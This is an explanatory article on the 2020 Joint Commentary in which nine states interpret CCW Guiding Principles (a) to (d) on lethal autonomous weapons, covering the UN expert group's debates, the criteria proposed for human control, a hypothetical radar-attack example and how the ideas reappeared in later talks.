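# The 2020 Joint Commentary on the CCW Guiding Principles for lethal autonomous weapons

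## Why did nine states write a joint commentary in 2020?

In 2020, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand sent the Joint Commentary, a paper on lethal autonomous weapons, to a United Nations expert group in Geneva. The group uses the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, though states had not agreed on a definition by 2020. In 2019, they had agreed on eleven Guiding Principles, lettered (a) to (k). The nine states interpreted the first four and used them to set out what human control over such weapons should mean.

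### The convention and its expert group

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. One protocol, for example, bans blinding lasers. The convention had 125 parties in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). They decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision that all the others want.

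The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and held informal meetings from 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks since 2017. Every CCW party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter on 2019 in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, quotes the group's mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning the technology. States deliberately kept the mandate vague because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed widely about what the problem was and what to do about it.

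States disagreed mainly over whether international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Nobody in the GGE denied that IHL covers these weapons. It obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. In 2019 Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for further legal measures, and the Russian and American delegations argued that the technology could improve compliance by making force more precise. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan expected it to make compliance worse. Brazil's delegation warned that such weapons could dilute accountability, the principle that people answer in law for what they chose to do.

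Many states therefore wanted a legally binding instrument, either a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a joint statement of commitments that would not be legally binding but might later lead to a code of conduct.

### Ten principles and then an eleventh

In 2018 the GGE collected the points on which its members did agree into ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, which became (c), and the CCW's parties adopted the full set that November. The four that matter here run as follows:

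- **(a)** IHL "continues to apply fully" to every weapons system, and that covers LAWS that states might develop or use.
- **(b)** Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle.
- **(c)** Human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and occur at various stages of the life cycle, should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, IHL in particular. Its "quality and extent" depend on a range of factors, among them the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.
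- **(d)** States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon within the CCW's framework, including by operating it "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

Principles (e) to (k) cover legal reviews of new weapons; safeguards against hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation; risk assessment; the use of the technology to uphold IHL; the need to avoid anthropomorphising machines; the protection of peaceful uses; and the suitability of the CCW as a framework.

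The phrase "human-machine interaction" in principle (c) came from a dispute over terms. Most delegations spoke of "human control". Australia and the United States objected that people can read "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the Americans preferred "human judgement", the term in their own defence department's directive. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom then offered compromise terms, from "human supervision" to "type and degree of human-machine interaction". Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, which later co-wrote the Joint Commentary, had submitted a working paper together in March 2019. The US delegation insisted that "human control" should not stand alone in the GGE's 2019 report. The group removed it, which annoyed Brazil and Costa Rica among others, and adopted "human-machine interaction" as the umbrella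 term.

To reach agreement, states made the principles non-binding and affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Principle (c) ties the human role to compliance with the law but does not set a minimum for that role or specify who must be able to understand, limit or stop a weapon, or when. Governments could therefore accept it whether they thought careful design and testing were sufficient or wanted an operator to be able to call off every strike.

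Richard Moyes made a similar complaint in his paragraph-by-paragraph *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. He thought principle (a) added nothing, since no state had argued that IHL did not apply, and did some harm by leaving out human rights law, which matters when weapons are used outside the conduct of war. He credited principle (b) with recognising that the rule of proportionality is an obligation on people, which even some opponents of autonomous weapons forget when they ask whether a machine can "apply" it.

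Moyes objected to (d) because a chain of command can make an officer formally accountable for a system with so much scope for action that nobody could reasonably hold the officer responsible for the result. He warned that if armed forces adopt such systems step by step, accountability and responsibility may be spread so widely that neither really falls on anyone.

Moyes was somewhat less critical of principle (c), calling it a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Its reference to operational context could mean the circumstances of one particular operation, or merely that the system will be at sea. He also stressed that the introduction presents the principles as guidance for further work, so they could hardly be the end product of that work. France and Germany had by then put the same eleven principles into a declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism,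 a diplomatic initiative. Moyes thought this let them say they had delivered the political declaration they had earlier promised, with the content unchanged. His criticism of (c) mattered most for what followed, because the GGE had been arguing about the amount of human control, and (c) left it unsettled.

### The task for 2020 and the chair's invitation

The CCW's parties gave the GGE two years to use the principles as a basis for consensus recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework". "Normative" suggests rules and "operational" suggests how armed forces would apply them. The phrase was broad enough to cover a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices. The recommendations were due at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, planned for December 2021.

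Even this took a long struggle. Russia opposed the word "development", arguing that only the Review Conference could change the mandate, but the word stayed in. Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the two years. Russia alone insisted on 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and 10 to 20 in 2021.

Jānis Kārkliņš, Latvia's ambassador in Geneva, chaired the GGE in 2020. On 20 February he explained his plans at a seminar that Brazil held for diplomats, soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro. *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation, contains his speech. He said he could not make countries change their positions, but he suggested an approach based on human rights work, which he also covered in Geneva. The committees that monitor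 human rights treaties sometimes write commentaries on how states should implement a given provision. Kārkliņš suggested that each CCW state might write a commentary on how it "operationalised" the eleven principles, or put them into practice at home. Common approaches might then emerge, he said, and provide some guidance for the framework.

The analogy was loose, because human rights committees comment on treaties that already bind states, whereas Kārkliņš was asking governments to comment on their own non-binding text. Still, commentaries allowed states to work on substance without first choosing between a treaty and a declaration. He also had in mind the CCW's expert group on cluster munitions, which had ended in 2008 without a result, after which the subject disappeared from the convention's agenda.

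Germany held the next gathering, an online forum run from Berlin, on 1 and 2 April. More than 300 people from 70 countries registered. By then Kārkliņš had formally asked for the commentaries. Geyer and Acheson (2020) report in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* that the speakers on the Guiding Principles, from Belgium, Chile, France and Brazil, all treated principle (c) as the cornerstone. Belgium's Murielle Marchand advised against adding principles for the sake of it. She wanted states to "unpack" the existing ones, especially (c), and develop criteria for judging whether a weapon can comply with IHL, with the 2019 paper by Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg as a possible starting point.

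Chile's Pamela Moraga also wanted the principles explained in more detail, and she named (c), followed by (a), (b), (d) and (h), as the important ones. The Joint Commentary later covered four of those five. But she distrusted the chair's method. She argued that the principles were meant to guide the GGE, and that states that "operationalised" them nationally would be treating them as binding norms and ends in themselves. She also feared that comparing national practice would favour the countries developing autonomous weapons over those that wanted to prohibit them. Amanda Wall, an American official at the same forum, welcomed the request for commentaries.

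The pandemic made the written exercise more important than Kārkliņš could have planned. The GGE was due to meet for five days in June and five in August. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter on 2020, Bruun writes that most states were ready to meet online or in a mixed format, but Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela raised practical objections such as time differences and unequal access to technology. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person. The group settled on mixed sessions in September and November, but only the first took place.

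In the meantime the talks continued largely in writing. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), on behalf of a coalition of 160 non-governmental organisations, went beyond the chair's question and urged states to start negotiating a treaty. Kārkliņš left the chair before the September session, and Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had led the group in 2019, took over again.

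### Nine authors, one submission

The nine governments that answered together had disagreed on some points. The Library of Congress' *Brazil* notes that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of LAWS (selecting and engaging targets). Germany had backed a political declaration instead. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg had looked for wording that both sides could accept. Mexico had joined Austria and Brazil in 2019 in complaining that the debate neglected ethics, and New Zealand's delegation would argue for "meaningful human control" at the September session.

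These states shared a concern with the human role, which is probably why they wrote together. A shared reading of principles (a) to (d) let them put human control back at the centre of the discussion, a year after the GGE dropped the phrase from its report, without first settling their differences over a treaty. It also partly answered Moraga's objection, because the nine governments were interpreting the principles together rather than reporting on what their own armed forces do.

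For most of the nine states, the joint commentary was also their only written contribution before the September session. Human Rights Watch's report lists separate submissions from Austria, Brazil and Germany, but none from Belgium, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico or New Zealand.

The exact date of the paper is uncertain. It came after the chair's request in spring 2020 and, according to Human Rights Watch, before the session opened on 21 September. Reaching Critical Will's online archive, *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, lists it with the other commentaries but gives no date. The archive gives the first author as "Austrialia", a misprint for Austria. Ireland named Austria as a co-author when it cited the paper in September, and Australia submitted its own commentary.

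The Joint Commentary also received no official document number. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists seven numbered working papers for the 2020 session, including two from Brazil, but not the Joint Commentary. The nine states submitted it to the GGE, which neither negotiated nor adopted it, and it committed no other states.

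## What does the Joint Commentary say about principles (a) to (d)?

*Joint "Commentary" on Guiding Principles A, B, C and D* dates from September 2020, according to Lewis (2020) in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, a Harvard Law School collection. The file name on the UN disarmament office's website includes the date 1 September. The account below relies on Human Rights Watch's reporting of Ireland's statements citing the paper, and on references to the paper in studies by Article 36 and SIPRI, not on the full text. These sources contain much about principle (c) but only fragments about the other three. They do not show whether the nine states wrote "must", "should" or "could" under each principle.

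### Principle (a): which law applies

The nine states seem to have added content to principle (a), which no government disputed, by invoking the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899. Under the 1977 version of the clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A 2021 SIPRI study of IHL and autonomous weapons cites the Joint Commentary among its sources on how to interpret the clause.

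Lawyers and governments disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some treat it as customary law or an independent source of law, others as moral guidance. The disagreement matters because no IHL treaty mentions autonomous weapons. If the clause is a source of law, a government could argue that a weapon is unlawful because it offends against humanity, even if it only hits military targets. Under the moral reading, that argument would only be a reason to write a new rule. In 2017 Switzerland proposed, as a minimum reading, that a weapon or practice that runs counter to the clause is not legal just because no treaty explicitly prohibits it. SIPRI does not report which reading the nine preferred.

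### Principles (b) and (d): who answers for the weapon

Principle (b) keeps people responsible, but SIPRI points out that it leaves open how far they may rely on a machine when they decide to use a weapon. SIPRI describes three positions among states and experts. Some think people must make the judgements IHL requires themselves, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Others care mainly about results and could accept a machine process that led to less unlawful harm. A third group holds that only people can be responsible, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this reduces harm.

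SIPRI cites Germany's separate commentary of June 2020 as an example of the third position, so at least one of the nine authors was willing to let machines assist with legal judgements. The criteria Ireland later cited are compatible with this, because they concern what people can limit, supervise and stop, and do not require a person to do all the work of finding a target.

Principle (d) requires accountability within a chain of human command. Human Rights Watch reports that on 22 September 2020 Ireland's delegation described human control as a means of ensuring accountability under international law. The rules on war crimes help explain why. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, only human beings can be guilty, and the prosecution must normally prove intent and knowledge. It would probably be hard to convict an officer who could not have foreseen what a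 weapon would do and could not stop it. Commanders can also be liable for crimes committed by subordinates they failed to control, but a machine cannot commit a crime.

The state might still be responsible for the attack, because the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own. But principle (d) would then mean little for anyone in the chain of command, much as Moyes had objected. Requiring the officer in charge to have real control is one way to meet that objection.

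The Joint Commentary does not settle which officer is responsible. SIPRI found disagreement over whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon must rest with a single commander or may be shared by several people. The question is harder still because engineers and technicians make choices years earlier that help determine what the weapon does. The passages that Ireland cited refer to "human" supervision and "human" validation but do not specify who should carry them out.

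### Principle (c): what control requires

Ireland, citing the Joint Commentary, referred to "the degree of human control" rather than the "human-machine interaction" in principle (c). According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, Ireland spoke twice on 23 September and drew on the Joint Commentary both times, first in the debate on the human element in the use of force and then in the discussion of Kārkliņš's paper comparing the national commentaries.

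In the first statement, Ireland called human control "intrinsically linked to the important ethical and moral considerations" in the GGE's work. This goes further than principle (c), in which the stated purpose of human-machine interaction is compliance with international law. If compliance is the only purpose, a government can argue that a machine needs less human control if it identifies targets more accurately than soldiers do. If the purpose is also ethical, others can reply that a person should make certain decisions however accurate the machine is. Ireland did not specify which decisions, and the criteria it then cited contain no separate ethical test.

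Those criteria are meant to ensure compliance with the law. Ireland argued that they should be open to objective evaluation, presumably so that a lawyer or tester could check whether a particular weapon meets them. That would improve on principle (c), which contains no such test.

*'Autonomous' Weapons* (Minor 2020), a policy paper for Article 36, quotes the Joint Commentary on the need for "reliability and predictability in the identification, selection and engagement of targets". A weapon is reliable if it works consistently under the same conditions, and predictable if the user can also anticipate what it will do in the conditions of the actual attack. A weapon that performs reliably on a test range might still surprise its operator in a city full of signals and shapes it was never tested on.

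Without this knowledge, the rule of proportionality is hard to apply, because the person planning the attack has to estimate the civilian harm in advance. Austria likewise argued in its own statement of 22 September that both qualities help in estimating the effects of a particular use of force. Minor also lists the Joint Commentary among the papers that mentioned limits on the types of target a system may attack, though she notes that these papers did not necessarily discuss which types.

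**Limits of place and time.** In its second statement, Ireland said that the nine had called for "adequate environmental limits, including spatial and temporal limits". These were to ensure that decisions made in planning, including legal assessments, are "respected throughout the execution stage". ("Environmental" appears to mean the surroundings in which the weapon operates, not nature.)

The reasoning depends on the gap between a human decision and the use of force. Before an attack, IHL requires precautions that include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choosing weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Those responsible make these judgements, like the one on proportionality, about a particular place and time. An autonomous weapon may strike much later, at a spot that nobody chose in advance. A road that was empty during planning may have traffic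 on it by then. The limits guard against attacks based on a legal assessment that no longer fits the facts. Minor thinks that the Joint Commentary could be read as requiring force to stay close enough to the legal judgement behind it.

The criterion depends mostly on what counts as "adequate", and Ireland gave no figures. A general figure would make little sense, since an hour over open sea and an hour over a town involve different risks. But without a method for setting the limits, two governments could accept the criterion and apply it very differently.

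**Supervision and the power to stop.** Planning cannot cover everything, and IHL also obliges those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Ireland's first statement therefore included a test of whether human control allows people to supervise the weapon and to "interrupt or deactivate the carrying out of autonomous functions".

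Both abilities are necessary because an operator can stop a strike that is going wrong only by receiving information that reveals the problem and having a command to abort. The operator also needs enough time to react. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) similarly says of precautions that users must be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react. An unpredictable weapon would therefore be difficult to supervise even with a perfect video link. Ireland did not say how late in an attack the power to stop must remain available, or whether one person may supervise many weapons at once.

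The same test covers human intervention to prevent "redefinition of the weapon system's mission without human validation". This criterion concerns a weapon that works as designed and stays within its limits, but moves on to a task that nobody approved. For example, a system that fails to find tanks might begin to attack lorries because its software ranks them as the next most valuable target. The lorries might belong to an aid agency. Even if they are military, the commander assessed only an attack on tanks, so nobody has weighed the likely civilian harm from striking the lorries.

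It is hard to say when a mission has changed. Choosing between two tanks of the same model is presumably part of the original task. It is less clear whether following one of them into a village is too, and the answer may depend on how broadly the commander worded the order. If the order were to attack "enemy forces in the sector", the software would almost never need to redefine it. The criterion therefore restricts the software only if the original mission is fairly specific.

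### An illustration: a search for radars

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from the Joint Commentary. An army wants to destroy the radars of an air-defence battery. It uses a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target and then dives into it. The commander limits the munition to a 10-by-10-kilometre square and a 40-minute flight, from 9:30 to 10:10. Its software compares radio signals with the stored profile of one type of military radar. Reconnaissance at 9:00 found no civilians near the battery, but buses evacuating a nearby town will drive through the square from 11:00. The operator has a video link and can call off an attack until five seconds before impact.

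Whether the munition is predictable depends on its testing. The army needs evidence that the software does not mistake, say, a weather radar for the military type, even amid the other signals in the area that morning. Suppose the army has this evidence.

At 120 kilometres per hour, the munition could travel 80 kilometres within the 40-minute time limit. Without a boundary, it could reach roughly 20,000 square kilometres, about 200 times the area that the commander's staff examined. The boundary confines the attack to the 100 square kilometres they examined, and the time limit ends it 50 minutes before the buses arrive.

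The operator can break off a dive if a civilian vehicle stops beside the radar. If the munition finds no radar, its software cannot switch to the battery's missile launchers or search the neighbouring square until the operator approves the change. The attack therefore meets all the criteria if five seconds is an acceptable cut-off.

If the flight time were three hours instead of 40 minutes, with the same search square, target radar and operator supervision, the munition would fly until 12:30. For the last 90 minutes, there might be buses in an area that the commander had assessed as free of civilians. The time limit would no longer be adequate, because it would allow an attack outside the period that the legal assessment covered. The operator might notice the buses and intervene, but would then have to correct, in seconds, a judgement that the commander should have made before launch. The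 commander could fix this by shortening the flight or making a new assessment before 11:00.

If the enemy instead jams the communications link at 9:45 in the earlier example of the 40-minute flight, the boundary and time limit still hold for the remaining 25 minutes, and the legal assessment is still valid. But the operator can no longer see the target, stop a dive or approve a new task. If the munition continues to search and attack, it fails the test of supervision and interruption. Its software may still prevent a change of mission, but no person can step in if that safeguard fails.

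The army could instead program the munition to stop attacking as soon as it loses the link. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, recommends this rule for systems that lose a permission because the evidence supporting it has degraded: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, the munition's permission to attack would end at 9:45. If the link came back at 9:55, the munition would not resume attacking until the operator had checked the area again.

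Such a rule prevents an unsupervised strike, but it is less clear whether it counts as human intervention. Read strictly, Ireland's words require that a person be able to act during the attack, so the munition may attack only while the link works. On a looser reading, people have already intervened by writing the abort rule, and they could also write a rule that lets the munition carry on for a few minutes. Minor gives a reason to be wary of the looser reading. She argues that a device such as a self-destruct mechanism may support a time limit but is not itself a principle of control, and that states should agree on what people must be able to do before they discuss the technology. The choice between the readings matters to armed forces because an enemy that operates air-defence radars can probably also jam a link.

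## Did the Joint Commentary call for a treaty, and how did other states see the matter in 2020?

The nine states probably did not jointly call for a treaty. None of the passages that Ireland quoted in Geneva, or that Article 36 and SIPRI cite, mentions a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, searched the September 2020 statements for support and published the results in *Areas of Alignment* (2021). *Areas of Alignment* cites the Joint Commentary on ethics, supervision and limits of place and time, but not as a call for new law. Human Rights Watch would have been unlikely to leave out such a call from nine governments, including Germany.

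Governments on both sides of the treaty dispute can use the criteria for human control, because the criteria are meant to ensure compliance with the law. A government that thinks IHL already requires such control can treat them as an interpretation of existing duties, while one that thinks IHL has a gap can use them to draft a treaty.

### What the authors wanted separately

Brazil had asked for a treaty in its own name only weeks earlier. Its working paper of 6 August, which FUNAG reprints, proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The protocol could also add specific duties for selecting and engaging targets, ban some categories of weapon, and set up verification and regular review meetings. Brazil pointed out that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were fully operational before treaties regulated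 them. Autonomous weapons were still developing and would continue to, so Brazil saw no sense in waiting for the technology to mature.

The same paper also welcomed political declarations, corporate codes of conduct and shared military doctrine as steps toward a treaty. Brazil therefore had no reason to reject a joint text that did not call for one.

On 21 September, Austria called for an "early start of negotiations" on a binding instrument. Chile wanted to prohibit weapons that humans cannot control and weapons that make life-or-death decisions. The known passages of the Joint Commentary concern how much control people need over a weapon and contain no such prohibition.

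Germany's position was more guarded. It delivered its opening statement jointly with France, its partner in promoting a political declaration. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) reports that France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called moves towards a treaty "premature" that week. It does not list Germany among them, and Bruun does not name Germany among the states for or against starting negotiations. Germany supported limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, and suggested that designers and developers should be accountable too. These views are consistent with the Joint Commentary but do not imply a treaty.

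In its statement of 24 September, the Campaign granted that political declarations have merit but called them insufficient for "killer robots".

A chair's summary of the GGE's 2020–2021 work, described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, includes four policy options:

- a legally binding instrument;
- a political declaration, which might contain principles such as human control;
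- a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice;
- no further legal measures.

The nine states' criteria could go into any of the first three.

### Does existing law require human control?

If IHL already requires human control, states can insist on it without a treaty. But *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles*, dated 1 September 2020, implies that IHL contains no requirement of human control as such. Its comments on principles (a) to (d) never use the phrase "human control". They describe what IHL requires of people and treat the machine as a tool for carrying out a commander's intent.

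The argument is roughly that IHL places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, so a weapon cannot itself violate the law, however "smart" it is. Commanders must obey the rules on attacks, and others must judge their decisions by the information available at the time. On this argument, a commander has complied if the weapon reliably does what the commander lawfully intended, even if nobody could steer it after launch.

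The difficult case is a weapon that picks targets the commander did not know about. The Americans thought its use could still satisfy the rule of distinction if the area under attack was itself a military objective, or if the commander intended to hit a class of military targets and had a system that did so reliably. Their example is an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles. No one selects each projectile, but the commander intends to stop all of them.

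Time and place also matter in this argument, but mainly as information for the commander, who must consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it performs and what precautions are in place. Monitoring the weapon or fitting it with a self-destruct mechanism "may" be an appropriate precaution. The United States also wanted operators to have clear procedures for switching functions off, but proposed this as a way to help carry out human intent.

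In the hypothetical radar attack, the enemy jams the link at 9:45. Under the American argument, the munition could lawfully keep searching until 10:10 if the estimate of civilian harm still held, but it would have to stop under the strict reading of Ireland's words.

Supporters of human control replied that it is how people comply with IHL. Italy told the September session that only human judgement can make the assessments the law requires in a specific environment. In its second working paper, of 19 August, Brazil wrote that "human judgment" concerns the decision to deploy a weapon, including doctrine and rules of engagement, while "human control" concerns the weapon's operation. Even if an officer judges well at launch, the weapon may then do something the officer never intended. Brazil concluded that people must be able to supervise the attack, intervene and deactivate the weapon.

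Brazil also wanted someone to be accountable for unintended results. It suggested requiring a supervisor to enter a password before a weapon could switch from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode. The United States, by contrast, proposed that the GGE recognise that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL.

Brazil's reply is strongest against weapons that learn and reprogram themselves, which it considered "essentially unpredictable in the long run". The United States also wanted weapons engineered to perform as anticipated, so it would have grounds to object to many of these systems. The disagreement is harder to resolve for a well-tested, reliable weapon that nobody can stop. If control is only a means of complying with the law, its supporters have to explain why testing and careful planning cannot achieve the same result. Brazil accepted that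 missile defence leaves too little time for human decisions and allowed more autonomy there, but it wanted stricter control over offensive weapons, especially in populated areas.

### Other proposals in 2020

The United Kingdom, like the United States, favoured the term "human-machine teaming", according to Bruun. The term suggests that person and machine divide the work, but it leaves open whether the person must be able to overrule the machine. The British government elaborated on the type and degree of human involvement in a working paper, but only on 18 November, after the session.

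Russia went further in defending automation. According to an informal translation in Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, the Russian government said its highly automated systems reduce mistakes that stem from an operator's mental state or even moral attitudes. The nine states, by contrast, wanted a person to be able to interrupt an attack.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Venezuela submitted the movement's paper in September. The movement also warned of arms races, hacking and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Its support helps explain why the Campaign counted more than 65 of the 125 CCW parties, just over half, as backing group statements for a treaty. That count should be treated with some caution, because India belongs to the movement but Bruun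 lists it among the states that thought a treaty would be counter-productive.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI took a more practical approach in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, their joint report of June 2020. Brazil's second paper picks out the report's three kinds of control measure, given here with simple illustrations:

- **controls on the weapon's parameters**, such as a limit on its flight time or the targets it may attack;
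- **controls on the environment**, such as keeping civilians out of the area;
- **controls through human-machine interaction**, such as a link that lets an operator call off a strike.

The ICRC and SIPRI scheme covers the nine states' limits of place and time and their test of supervision. It also includes, as a form of control, changing the surroundings to make an attack safer, which the passages Ireland quoted do not mention. In the radar example, the army could close the road to the buses instead of shortening the flight, and this would still work if the enemy jammed the link.

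### The September session

The session ran from 21 to 25 September. Fifty-six states took part, compared with an average of about 90 at earlier meetings. Human Rights Watch describes all 56 as CCW parties, but the Campaign notes that Egypt had only signed the convention. Of the nine authors, only Luxembourg is missing from the Campaign's list of participants.

By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 referred to "meaningful human control". All eight authors who attended are among the 30. Germany and Chile are not among the 16, but that may only reflect what their delegates happened to say that week. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel and China are not on either list.

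A government's use of the term "human control" was a poor guide to its position on a treaty. France, India, Japan and the Netherlands all used the term, and Bruun reports that all four opposed starting treaty negotiations. China did not use it by this count, but suggested a binding instrument modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers.

### What Kārkliņš found in common

By then Kārkliņš had published his comparison of the national commentaries, usually called the commonalities paper. Bruun lists its six points, which the table compares with what is known of the Joint Commentary.

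| Point in Kārkliņš's paper | Joint Commentary |
|---|---|
| IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use | Matches principle (a); the nine also invoked the Martens Clause |
| The Guiding Principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle | Partial match: principle (b) covers the life cycle, but the quoted criteria concern planning and carrying out attacks |
| The type and extent of human involvement or control need further work | Same subject, but the nine had already proposed criteria |
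| States need national measures to ensure lawful use | No clear match |
| Legal reviews must consider the special features of the technology | Outside its scope: principle (e) |
| The CCW remains the appropriate framework | Outside its scope: principle (k) |

On the third and most important point, Kārkliņš could say that states agreed on the need to discuss human control, but not that they agreed on how much was needed. His wording, "involvement or control", also avoided choosing between the two terms. The Joint Commentary had gone further by listing things a person must be able to do.

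He also left out the treaty question, on which states had no common view. The Campaign, which had read all the commentaries, said in its opening statement that "many" found a clear need for a binding instrument. A list of points that nearly all states share will leave out a demand made by many if others reject it.

The matches are weak evidence that the Joint Commentary influenced Kārkliņš. The Joint Commentary's file name is dated 1 September, a month after the deadline for commentaries given in Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. UNODA also dates Kārkliņš's paper to 1 September, but Reaching Critical Will lists it under 15 September. He may have seen a draft of the Joint Commentary, or the final text if the later date is right. But several of his points were already in the Guiding Principles, so he could have taken them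 from there.

### The chair's summary and Russia's objection

Gjorgjinski's Chairperson's Summary, published on 19 April 2021, contains his personal observations on the discussion and on 30 written submissions. He came closer to the Joint Commentary than Kārkliņš had. He recorded that several delegations considered it relevant to limit a weapon's operating time, its range and the functions it may perform autonomously. He also listed a person's ability to "deactivate or override" a weapon, and he referred repeatedly to predictability. These points correspond to the nine states' limits on place and time, their power to interrupt an attack and their demand for predictable weapons.

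The parts of the summary that Human Rights Watch quotes contain no direct equivalent of their test against a weapon redefining its own mission. A limit on autonomous functions could serve a similar purpose, but it would not necessarily require a person to approve each new task. Gjorgjinski also raised the concern that biased data could worsen racial or gender discrimination, which the known passages of the Joint Commentary do not mention.

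On the legal dispute, he reported a "widely held view" that IHL requires "human control, involvement or judgement". By listing three alternatives, he accommodated the positions of both the United States and the nine states. He also saw an emerging consensus that nobody could lawfully use fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. This is close to a prohibition, but he took no position on whether states should adopt one.

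Neither chair's document bound any government. Each chair wrote in his own name, and the September session took no decisions. Even if the GGE had adopted the texts by consensus, it could only have made recommendations to the CCW's parties. To create new legal duties, those parties would have had to negotiate a treaty or protocol.

Russia's absence weakened the documents politically as well. According to Just Security, this was the first time Russia had stayed away since the GGE was established. Chile's delegate said that "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". Because the group works by consensus, the other states could not assume that Russia would accept an outcome based on their common ground.

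Russia later objected to the mix of online and in-person attendance and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. The parties did not settle the 2021 programme until April, when they did so in writing. Russia set out its objection in a paper dated 13 April, and six days later Gjorgjinski's summary appeared as an official working paper of the 2020 session.

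## How much of the Joint Commentary reappears in later GGE work?

Several of the Joint Commentary's ideas reappear in later GGE work, some in very similar words, but there is little proof that the GGE took them from the nine states. By December 2025 the group's draft contained limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, a provision on switching it off, and a safeguard against a weapon changing its own mission. The case for influence is weaker because the nine soon split into different groups rather than continuing to press these points together, and because the known citations of the Joint Commentary come from Ireland, one of the nine, and from researchers at Article 36 and SIPRI, rather than from later GGE texts.

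### Seven of the nine in 2021

In June 2021 Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand filed a joint submission on what the GGE should recommend to the Review Conference that December. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists this submission and a second paper by the same seven states for the September–October session. The list is good evidence that most of the coalition kept working together, but it doesn't describe the papers' contents, so it doesn't show whether they repeated the 2020 wording on place and time, human intervention or changes of mission.

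Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which had all signed the seven-state submission, also filed their own paper. They presumably wanted to add something their four partners would not sign, or to state the shared position more strongly.

Germany instead wrote with France, with which it had earlier promoted a political declaration, and in the autumn the two proposed a panel of experts. Belgium may have been absent for a simpler reason. Its ambassador, Marc Pecsteen, chaired the GGE that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and a chair has to broker between delegations. In 2022, when a Brazilian ambassador was chair, Brazil was missing from a similar joint paper and Belgium was back, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

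Belgium and Germany still addressed the same questions through the EU (2021), which sent the GGE a contribution on 30 June. The contribution covered Guiding Principle (a), human responsibility, accountability and the "human element". Five of the nine states behind the Joint Commentary are EU members.

### New partners and the two-tier approach

The Review Conference of December 2021 did not open treaty negotiations. Under the mandate that followed, the GGE was to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, taking into account the CCW's existing protocols as one example.

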